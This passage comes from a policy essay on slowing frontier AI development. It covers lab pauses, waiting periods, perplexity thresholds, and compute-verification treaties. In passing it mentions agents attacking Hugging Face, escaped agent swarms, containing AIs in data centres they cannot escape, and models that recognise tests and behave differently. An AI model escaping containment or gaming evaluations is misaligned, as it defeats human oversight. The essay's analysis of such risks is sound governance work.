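Google did not hold back, as far as its releases show. The last of its four autumn models, Gemini 4 Neon, came out on 18 November, and Google says it ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. Anthropic also kept releasing models, so customers would hardly have noticed any restraint. Claude Opus 5.5 appeared ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November.

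This is weak evidence about what happens when a careful developer stops, because no leading developer has stopped. A delay to pretraining in November affects products many months later, and pauses of a few weeks are barely noticeable in a market where the leaders are already so close. But the record does support part of the replacement claim, because anyone who wanted a first-rate coding model in November could get one from Google, whatever Anthropic had decided about its next model.

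The claim that other labs would replace one that stopped is less convincing as a reason to continue. Replacing it would take time, and even a few months' delay has some value if safety research is making progress. Every lab can also make this claim, and if they all continue because of it, together they maintain the pace that each says it can't change.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, rejects the excuse on moral grounds. He argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. He supports "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), which the blogger Scott Alexander has argued against and thezvi has defended. On this view, a leading lab that shut down its capabilities work and said why would alarm governments more than any essay could.

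The doubt is that a company can stop as a warning with full effect only once. If it stops over a danger that outsiders can't see, and restarts a few months later with little to show, its next warning will count for less. A company that stays at the frontier also keeps its influence with governments and its access to models worth studying. Supporters of stopping can reply that waiting for a danger everyone can see may mean waiting too long. Nobody has tried it, so both sides are guessing at the size of the effect, which matters more than any other number in the arithmetic above.

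Anthropic has a different theory, which Amodei calls the "Race to the Top." In this theory, a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, publishes its methods, and attracts staff and customers until competitors have to match it. He admits that the company influences competitors more when it is in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field.

Events in the autumn give some support to the idea that one company's example can lead others to follow. Anthropic promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI soon made the same promise. In November OpenAI set the example by publishing a measure of its pretraining progress that it had previously kept secret, and Microsoft published a comparable score for its own model. Anthropic had not yet done so, possibly because American securities law restricts what a newly listed company can say.

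Openness spread in these cases, and it is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than lost time. The two summer pauses came within weeks of each other, but they may not be imitation, because each company had just had an accident of its own. The 14-day wait will be a better test, because a rival that copied it would give up some speed. thezvi also doubts that the race to the top can be separated from the capabilities race. If Anthropic's position at the front makes rivals hurry, the practices it spreads have to reduce risk by more than the hurry adds. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place.

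### A waiting period for every lab

Companies could try to slow down together without a law. Altman raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals at a September staff meeting, according to Siddiqui, who expected agreement to be difficult. Amodei notes that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally challenging and would need government support. His November essay therefore proposes five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a power to block models whose capabilities outpace their safeguards.

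Companies would assess risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. These requirements would cover incidents that product-only rules miss, such as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any customer had used them. Government agencies or licensed private bodies would then test the models.

Embedded evaluators would check whether the company was doing what it claimed. They would have roughly the same access as employees and would watch the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei takes the idea from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. This is his main answer to the complaint that outsiders can't verify a pause. An evaluator inside the company could see when a training run started and which models the researchers were using.

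Early experience with outside evaluators is mixed. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, METR found that capability on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that roughly 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI. Outsiders could hardly have learned this otherwise. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. thezvi says that neither company is giving evaluators full employee access, since both have intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who sees a breach but can't describe it in public would need a regulator to report to.

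METR's finding is also the best available reason for the speed limit. If Anthropic's models cause most of the acceleration, keeping the newest model out of capabilities research should slow progress. Amodei compares his 60-to-90-day waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, and an agency could make the waiting period much longer.

How much time would this buy? The AI Futures Project's estimates, which Lifland reports, can be set beside those in Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, who use the project's latest model:

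| Wait after each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The total delay is longer than one waiting period because the wait recurs with each generation of models. But it isn't much longer, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström doesn't account for that work when he multiplies 14 days by six future generations of Claude to get 84 days. The simulation gives a delay less than half as long, so his assumptions are optimistic, as he says himself.

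In Gould and Bostock's results, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by about 2.6 times the length of the wait, and a 60-day wait by about 2.1 times. Amodei hopes for a delay of at least one year. A one-year delay would take a wait of about six months per model if the multiple stayed near two, and a longer wait if it kept falling.

Even these figures assume full coverage, because Lifland's estimate applies the wait to every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could release many modest upgrades without ever having to wait. The exemption for safety work is another weak point, since research on how to train a more reliable model can also produce a more capable one. Anthropic currently decides for itself which work counts as safety work. Tech Trenches notes that the company's essay doesn't say whether anyone logs which jobs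 use the new model during the 14 days.

Amodei presents the 14 days as an experiment and a small first step, which is a fair answer to the objection that 14 days is too short. Lifland agrees that the practice is useful and thinks the 14-day rule, if kept throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay dangerous capabilities more than the six-week halt in pretraining, which has received most of the publicity.

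### When a regulator could say no

The power to block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching gains in safety could be much stronger. The length of any delay would depend on how quickly the company met the safety standard.

The difficulty is in judging whether it has. Lifland's group wants to cap the computing power that companies can use for AI research and development. A cap doesn't require anyone to decide how safe a model is, only to measure how much computing goes into making better ones. In a comment on Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Zach Stein-Perlman takes the same side. He argues that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, and that limits on finished models let companies go on collecting better algorithms in the meantime. (The danger of a sudden jump when a limit ends belongs to "Ways restraint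 could increase risk".)

A cap on computing would slow progress but not stop it, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using chips more efficiently. The cap looks easier to enforce now than the thresholds, which would be better targeted only if the science of evaluation were more advanced. Lifland still supports giving the government a power to block models, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

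### Perplexity as a common limit

A threshold needs a measure. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Developers divide text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had been given the probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

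log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N),

and perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, the uncertainty of a coin toss, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69. Lower scores mean better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives most of the scores below, and thezvi gives Microsoft's. The last column converts the scores into the typical probability of the correct token (a geometric mean), assuming they use natural logarithms.

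| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI model that began solving open mathematics problems | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% |

Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading chains of thought. He thinks AI may help discover better pretraining methods as soon as 2027, and that capabilities could then advance faster than the tools for overseeing them. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't specify the first limit or a starting date. The range from 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where surprises may appear, and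 he doesn't propose it as the limit.

The measure's one serious advantage is that it is a single number that changes steadily as pretraining improves, so no one has to guess in advance which dangerous skill to test for. It also has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki admits.

Scores from different companies aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers the score for each token. Suppose two models predict a ten-word sentence equally well, each with a total of 9.1 on the logarithmic scale. The one that splits it into 10 tokens scores 0.91, like GPT-4, and the one that splits it into 13 scores 0.70, at the edge of Pachocki's range. Dividing the total by the text's length in bytes, as Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests, would largely fix this if everyone used the same test text. Microsoft could compare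 its model with OpenAI's only because OpenAI gave it access to the test data.

A limit on perplexity would also miss progress after pretraining. thezvi reads OpenAI's chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Models improved greatly in that time, mostly through later training and longer reasoning, and a perplexity limit set in 2023 could have allowed nearly all of that improvement. This is a strong reason to use perplexity only alongside other measures, as Pachocki proposes, and much of the restraint would have to come from them.

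Developers could also cheat. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could easily worsen a model's perplexity while barely harming its useful abilities. Davidmanheim replies that most other measures are easier to game, but agrees that deliberately worsening a model's score on a known set of text would be easy. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's figures come from its private code, and outsiders currently can't repeat the measurement or verify the figures.

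### How much smarter than people?

Eight days after Pachocki's proposal, Altman and Brockman made a more ambitious one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says there is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as confidence in safety methods grew and human abilities improved. Companies would also have to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

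The ceiling would apply even if alignment worked. Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes OpenAI as saying that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" even if it is perfectly aligned. Amodei's thresholds, by contrast, let a company proceed once its safety work has caught up. A ceiling would give the public a say in how far AI should go, instead of leaving that to whoever solves alignment first.

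It is also by far the least developed of these proposals. The statement includes no number, timetable or enforcement body, and nobody has a scale that can compare a superintelligence with a person. OpenAI calls perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, its closest approximation to a model's IQ, but predicting text isn't the ability that would let a system escape human control. The company wants criteria for the first threshold based on whether people can monitor the model, which is more practical and close to what Pachocki asked for.

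OpenAI gives a commercial reason for wanting shared rules. It says it makes large safety decisions without knowing whether other labs follow comparable standards, and it doesn't want companies to suffer for being careful. This is plausible, but a leading company would also give this reason if it wanted to keep its competitors from catching up.

### Do the rules protect the companies that propose them?

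In a reply quoted by Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, gave critics' favourite version of this argument, which is that the leading labs can afford large legal teams, so they write the rules and shut later entrants out of the market. Tech Trenches adds that a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market can easily pay for government testing, resident evaluators and a three-month wait. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would bear the same costs with a fraction of the money.

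Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so it would not affect the vast majority of AI firms. It would burden the few rich challengers that are close to catching up, and some of those could afford it. In one respect, a waiting period also sets the leader back most, because the leader has to keep the best model out of its own research. But the leader gives up less of its position if every lab has to wait than if it waits alone. The rules can be in Anthropic's interest and still reduce risk, so it is more useful to ask whether their details favour safety or the company.

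Anthropic's record in Washington is awkward on that point. Tech Trenches recounts that *Politico* reported in October on a draft bill Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if the model posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After the leak, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state laws.

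The November essay takes nearly the opposite position. Amodei now says that federal law should mostly be a floor that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. thezvi criticises much of the essay but strongly agrees with him on both points. The essay may reflect a real change of mind, though Tech Trenches considers the leaked draft a better guide to what Anthropic wants. This will become clearer when the speed limit has a bill text and a sponsor, which it doesn't yet.

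Le Pogam also objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would control it. An agency that can stop a training run could favour a friendly company or punish a hostile one. Amodei asks for a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. That would help, but, as Lifland says, the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgements.

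### How long one country can wait

The estimates above suggest that the United States could accept a short delay and keep its lead, though many people think pacing at home is pointless or worse because American law doesn't bind Chinese companies. Amodei's shorter waiting period is 126 days, or about four months. If the United States leads by six to twelve months, that wait would use up between a third and about two-thirds of its lead. The country would still be ahead at the end, if the estimate of its lead is right and the lead doesn't shrink for other reasons.

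Amodei wants an extra year or two, but his own estimate of the lead is at most one year. Slowing down for that long and staying ahead would require a longer lead or slower progress in China, which is why he wants tighter controls on chip exports. thezvi agrees that America has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Better security also helps, because a thief who copies a model's weights can erase a lead immediately. Anthropic says it is using its six weeks partly to protect weights.

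Lifland's group wants a much longer slowdown than any American lead allows. It proposes that the United States pause first, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. The pause would be an opening offer, which the United States could withdraw if China kept racing. The longer the two governments took to agree on terms and a way to check compliance, the more of its lead the United States would lose.

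## An international agreement and how it could be checked

If the United States and China negotiate a slowdown, they can start from several existing drafts. The strictest, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would halt progress towards superintelligence, for decades if necessary. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders expect superintelligence built with today's methods to kill everyone. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A* would instead let AI advance under joint supervision. It would delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than in the same scenario without a deal.

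In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause, which would work by changing the kind of chips factories make. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the proposal for newspaper readers. Forethought, a research group, has sketched limits on only the most dangerous capabilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence, with each country ready to sabotage a rival's project.

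| Design | What it forbids | What it allows | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Large training runs; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, small training runs, narrow AI | Possibly decades | A proven science of alignment, among other conditions |
| Plan A | Training outside monitored sites or above a shared ceiling | Steady progress up to the level of top human experts | Until about 2040 | Confidence that AI systems are aligned |
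| Hardwired pause | Making chips that can train frontier models | Running approved models | About ten years | The end of the term, or training that has become too cheap to control |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Large training runs aimed at automating AI research or at catastrophic weapons | All other AI, even at frontier scale | Not stated | Not stated |
| Threat of sabotage | Any project that a rival finds threatening enough to attack | Whatever rivals tolerate | As long as attacks would work | Better defences, or war |

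### What the designs would stop

The draft treaty would limit AI training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they take. Runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal, and runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could legally train its equal from scratch. People could keep using existing models. A council led by the United States and China would govern the treaty and could change the limits.

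Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a multi-year record of solving the problems they take on and experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Governments would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build it. These conditions are demanding, and Scher and colleagues leave the details open.

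The text dates from November 2025, and it depends on stopping before AI can do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues say that after that point, an agreement has to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which takes more invasive checks. METR found that Anthropic's own models probably caused most of the company's recent acceleration, which suggests that this point is near or already past. A treaty signed in 2027 would probably need the more invasive checks.

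Under Plan A, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training stops while negotiators work out the rules. Training then resumes in monitored data centres. Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that both countries raise a capability ceiling together. In the mid-2030s they stop at about the level of the best human experts and set huge numbers of AI systems at that level to work on alignment, inside data centres the systems can't escape. They raise the ceiling further only when people trust the results, which happens around 2040 in the scenario.

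*Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives supporters' estimates of a roughly 50% chance that the deal dissolves or seriously weakens before 2040, and a 10% chance that a secret project reaches top-expert level undetected by then. The same page includes a harsher objection, that people would lose control of millions of genius-level agents regardless of how much regulation and transparency they had.

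Critics also doubt that Plan A settles enough to count as a deal. *AI 2040* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see what everyone is doing, but not how they would decide anything. A reply from the plan's side, under *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, argues that governments muddling through with full information would still do better than they do now. That is probably true, but a dispute over when to raise the ceiling could end the agreement. *Plan A by AI 2040* expects the hardest bargaining to be over the plan's caps on robots and computing power, because any formula for sharing them out would favour one country.

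The hardwired pause would stop the production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run a finished model but lack operations that training needs. Some would have an approved model's weights built into the circuits. Governments would retire the old chips as the new ones arrived. The main attraction is that a country could not quit quickly. It would have to make new training chips before starting a training run, whereas under a written agreement alone it could start one the next day with the chips it already had.

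Even so, AI would keep improving, because inference-only chips would make it cheaper for models to reason longer and produce better answers. Approved models could also devise better training methods during those ten years, though there would be few chips to test them on.

Forethought proposes leaving most frontier development alone. An international project would have a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at automating AI research, designing chips or producing things like engineered pathogens. Companies could profit from everything else, so they would have less reason to cheat. Governments would also subsidise helpful capabilities such as forecasting and policy analysis. Supervisors would work inside the few companies that can afford such large runs.

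The proposal's weakness is the line between permitted and forbidden models. Forethought itself worries that outsiders could turn a permitted model into a forbidden one with some further training. A reader commenting on the proposal asked what would count as AI that can do AI research, and as of late 2026 this is very hard to answer. A model that is good at writing software is good at a large part of AI research, and software is one of the main things customers want.

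### Following the chips

An inspector has to establish that the declared uses of computing power are the real ones, that declared data centres are used for nothing else, and that no undeclared data centres exist. All three depend on knowing where the chips are.

**Counting new chips.** One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. Only a few factories can produce AI chips. Inspectors at those factories could record each chip and make sure it went to a licensed buyer. They would miss chips already sold and chips from any supply chain a country built for itself. In an interview with Nautilus, a science magazine, Fithian says China has come closest to building its own supply chain but can make only the second-best kind of printing machine and still needs foreign parts.

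**Registering old chips.** Most existing chips sit in data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. Fithian adds that American businesses report such purchases to the tax authorities because they would otherwise lose large deductions. Scher and colleagues don't trust voluntary declarations and would add intelligence work, monitoring of power use, rewards for whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that all these methods together would find 98.5% of chips. The missing chips are the dangerous ones, because a government that planned to cheat would have bought its chips quietly beforehand and wouldn't claim tax deductions for them.

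**Inspecting data centres.** Under the draft treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At half that speed, 16 of them would take two weeks to reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring is supposed to begin, and four years to reach 10^24, where the ban begins. The owner of a small cluster could therefore pass the monitoring threshold undetected, but would find it hard to reach the banned level. Inspectors would still miss an undeclared site, or many small clusters working together over a network.

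AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* describes inspectors at the declared sites who would work alongside the staff, question them and examine the hardware. It compares an unapproved training run to a plane trying to take off without the control tower noticing.

**Checking what the chips do.** Inspectors then have to tell whether the chips are being used for training or inference. Scher and colleagues think this will at first require constant physical access to the chips, and may later rely on tamper-resistant mechanisms built into them. Carlsmith lists other aids that Aguirre has discussed, including chips that report their location, chips that connect only to approved machines, and meters for inference. Most of this technology isn't ready. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects the tools for Plan A to take one or two years, and has recommended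 grants to groups building them.

Reinforcement learning would be the hardest use to detect because most of it consists of a model attempting tasks. An inspector who saw only those attempts, and not the developer's adjustments to the weights, could easily mistake them for ordinary use by paying customers.

The best argument that such an agreement could work is that cheating would take so much hardware. Fithian puts the training of GPT-6 Astra at four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. A run of that size would be hard to disguise. But the argument gets weaker every year, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs.

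### Why algorithms are harder to check

A team can look for a better algorithm with some researchers and some chips for experiments, without anything a satellite could photograph, and its results fit on a memory stick. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) lists as a general problem of verification that it is harder to prove something isn't happening than to prove it is. This problem is especially serious for research.

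Scher and colleagues would ban the research anyway, because capabilities would otherwise keep rising even without new chips. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments could interview these people, protect whistleblowers and watch for unexplained moves. Inspectors would accept only methods on an approved list in training runs of permitted size, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research.

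Interviews and whistleblowing would work better as checks in some countries than in others. An American engineer who reported a secret programme might lose their career, while a Chinese engineer would risk far more. Both checks would also be weaker if AI agents did most of the research, because only a handful of people would need to know about a secret project, leaving fewer to interview or to come forward.

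If a government banned algorithmic research at home and seriously enforced the ban, the threat of prison would deter most people. To rule out a secret programme run by a rival government, inspectors would need surveillance powers that Carlsmith finds frightening in their own right (a danger discussed in "Ways restraint could increase risk"). But he notes that algorithmic research currently needs a lot of computing power for experiments. Controlling chips therefore slows this research too, but doesn't stop it.

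### How long a compute limit holds

Suppose that everyone stops at the frontier except one violator, who has a share s of the leader's computing power and keeps improving its algorithms. If these improvements multiply what a chip can achieve by g each year, the violator matches the frozen frontier after

12 × ln(1/s) / ln(g) months.

Estimates of g vary widely. In 2024, Ho and colleagues found a historical halving time of eight months, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.8 a year. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, put the factor at about six in December 2025, and a MIRI researcher has given 60 as an upper figure.

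| Yearly gain from algorithms | Violator with 10% of the leader's compute | With one-thirtieth | With 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 times (halving every 8 months) | 27 months | 39 months | 53 months |
| 6 times | 15 months | 23 months | 31 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 10 months | 13 months |

A violator with 1% of the frontier's chips takes twice as long to catch up as one with 10%, because it has to make up a factor of ten twice. Finding hidden chips can therefore add a substantial delay. If Astra's 100,000 chips represent the frontier, a violator with 10% has to hide 10,000 chips, worth over $300 million at H100 prices, and one with 1% has to hide only 1,000. A delay of a few years looks achievable if inspectors do well and algorithms improve at the historical rate. At the highest rate, even a violator with 1% catches up in about a year.

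Even the first row is very uncertain. Across the 95% interval of Ho and colleagues' estimate, the 27 months could be anything from 17 to 47. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2. A 10% violator who made one discovery of that size would need less than four months to reach the frontier at the historical rate of progress. If the hidden stock of chips doubled every two years, the 27 months would shrink to 20.

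A pause should slow algorithmic progress because, as Carlsmith expects, fewer people would work on capabilities, investors would lose interest, and researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. A small secret team would also lose access to ideas from published work. But if AI agents that automate research doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, every figure in the table would halve. A pause that began after such agents existed would leave the violator free to use them. I would not rely on the slower rates for a pause that starts in 2027 or later, unless it also limited the use of AI in research.

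If the frontier models were fairly safe when everyone stopped, a violator that matched them would still have to go well beyond them to build something catastrophic. This is partly why the AI Futures Project can give a secret project with one-thirtieth of a leading lab's former compute only a 10% chance of reaching top-expert level undetected by 2040, even though the table shows it matching the old frontier within 39 months. The AI Futures Project also has to assume that work with so few chips goes slowly.

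Governments could tighten the limits as algorithms improved, and Carlsmith thinks a regime designed this way could give reasonable confidence for at least a few years. But the limits would soon reach ordinary equipment. If efficiency triples every year, as Scher and colleagues assume, the allowance of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to shrink to a single chip within about two and a half years. Eventually inspectors would have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible. This problem is their main reason for restricting research as well as chips.

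### The shrinking time to respond

Violations matter less if the other side notices and reacts in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how much time it has. In the model, a follower starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's methods. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less to absorb, so it needs 12 months to catch up. If the follower cheats during a joint pause, the leader has those 12 months to find out and restart.

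The window gets shorter as the pause goes on, because both countries keep installing chips. In the model, their computing power doubles every six months, and a follower that starts cheating after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, while one that starts after two years needs 5.7 months.

The next step is to ask how likely detection must be. Gan assumes that joint restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an undetected breakout 3.2 and an open race 1. A cheat whom the other side catches in time gets the open race. If q is the chance of that, cheating doesn't pay as long as

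3.2 × (1 − q) + 1 × q ≤ 2.5,

so q has to be at least 32%. The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. The cost passes that limit when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens after 18.9 months of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months. Doubling it makes agreement impossible from the start.

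These dates are only illustrations, because no evidence establishes what the payoffs are. The model also assumes that catching up with a paused leader is a decisive victory, even though in its simulation the leader restarts and still reaches top-expert AI first. And 32% is a very low standard, because a cheat would succeed more than two times in three. Those odds might deter someone who calmly weighed the gains and losses, but they would hardly reassure a government that feared extinction. To cut the cheat's chance of success to 10%, the two countries would need about three and a half times as much monitoring as they would be willing to pay for.

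The direction of the result is more robust than the dates. A pause becomes harder to protect as chips pile up, which counts in favour of the hardwired pause, under which the stock of training chips would shrink, and against Plan A, whose final pause of five years is more than three times as long as 18.9 months. *Plan A by AI 2040* caps the growth of computing power at fourfold a year, the same rate as the doubling every six months that Gan assumes. A much lower cap would help, as would an agreement that defined its limit by the time a violator would need to reach dangerous capabilities, which *AI breakout time a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* suggests.

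### Deterrence by sabotage

Under all of these agreements, a country can still expel the inspectors and continue its project openly. Scher and colleagues would respond first with diplomacy and sanctions, and in the end with action to disrupt the project.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of disruption can do much to restrain AI projects without a treaty. If a country knows that its rivals would sabotage a project they found too dangerous, it has less reason to start one. Carlsmith sees a serious advantage here, because the arrangement could grow out of the existing balance of power without anyone having to design it. But he also thinks it looks dangerously unstable, since it works only while countries can't defend their projects against attack.

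The threat of sabotage has other problems. A country can only sabotage a project it knows about, so the threat does little against secret work on algorithms. It also gives every country a reason to hide or bury its data centres. Without agreed limits, a government has to guess which of its projects would provoke an attack, and a wrong guess could start a war between nuclear powers. The threat also might not slow the race as a whole, because two countries advancing side by side might each tolerate the other's progress.

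Sabotage makes more sense as a backstop to an agreement. Carlsmith suggests that the parties could deliberately build approved data centres where the other side could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Plan A includes a version of this called "mutually assured compute destruction". Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* explains that the purpose is to prevent any state from safely using a large cluster for a sudden dash to superintelligence. Under an agreement, the threat of sabotage has a clear trigger, and inspectors provide the evidence that it has been met.

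### Who approves the next step

Suppose the pause holds and an American company believes its next model is safe. A domestic regulator could review the company's evidence in confidence, but Carlsmith sees no equivalent between rival states. The evidence would explain how the company trains its models, and if any international reviewer were loyal to China, the US government would assume that China had learned these secrets the same day. The secrets would help any hidden project, so the agreement would not hold for as long.

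Plan A accepts this and has companies publish nearly everything. Kokotajlo told Axios' *First look* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders can check their work. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* welcomes the idea because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop them. Publishing this much would also solve much of the approval problem, because the reviewers would have nothing left to leak.

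Publishing methods would mainly disadvantage the leader. In the earlier calculation, a violator with 10% of the compute and the leader's algorithms catches up in 27 months at the historical rate. If its algorithms were six months out of date, it would need 33 months. Publishing today's methods would therefore let a violator catch up about six months sooner, which seems bearable. Continued publication would shorten the time further, because it would give the hidden project improvements that it could never have found with its few chips. National security officials may refuse in either case, and Carlsmith expects them to.

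Under the draft treaty or the hardwired pause, nobody has to judge whether a rival's model is safe until the restrictions end, but then somebody must. One country could also impose limits on the others without letting them review its own work, but this would concentrate power in that country.

More modestly, countries could share their tests and keep their models secret. Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that the United States and China would both benefit from exchanging tests and safeguards, and that China may well produce some of the next advances. For four years China has also made companies register and test their models, so it already has officials who know how to run such a system. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cautions that cooperation between rivals carries its own risks. Shared tests would also be unreliable if models could recognise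 them and behave differently without being caught. Perhaps an AI system could one day read the secret evidence and report only a verdict, but both governments would have to trust that system.

### What governments have agreed so far

Before the American and Chinese presidents met in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that the two countries could begin to make the time that AI safety needs. The summit produced a smaller result. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026) reports that China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its own statement.

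As announced, the dialogue commits the two governments to talk and to warn each other, but it doesn't limit development or provide for inspections. A warning channel is still worth having, because a swarm of agents that escaped in one country could easily attack companies in the other, and the victim might take it for a hostile act. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare ways of checking an agreement. Preparing those checks would be the most useful next step, since the tools take years to develop and both sides can work on them without promising a slowdown. Even so, Nautilus reported later in the autumn that both governments had refused to slow AI through regulation.

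In November a different group of governments signed the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, lists Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories, along with ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies promise to allow some independent testing, give early warning of dangers and shut systems down when they go wrong. The signatories also agree to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models and to develop common technical standards.

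The call contains no pause or cap, and it is unclear how anyone would enforce its promises. The United States, China, Google and Meta haven't signed, though the list remains open. The Dutch signature could matter more than the others if governments ever try to control the supply of chips, because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is a Dutch company. But governments would also need the cooperation of the countries that design and make the chips.

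## What past attempts to restrain technologies show

Governments and scientists have already tried to restrain other technologies with most of the methods now proposed for AI, including international ownership, inspections, a production phase-out and a voluntary pause. The results range from complete failure to the slow recovery of the ozone layer. The lessons for AI depend on why each attempt turned out as it did.

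### Nuclear weapons

In June 1946 the United States, the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its stockpile of fewer than a dozen. The offer grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, largely the work of the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The report proposed that a United Nations authority own or run every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb material. It argued that inspectors could not police such plants while rival nations owned them. If an international body ran the plants, a government that wanted a bomb would have to seize one, and everyone would notice.

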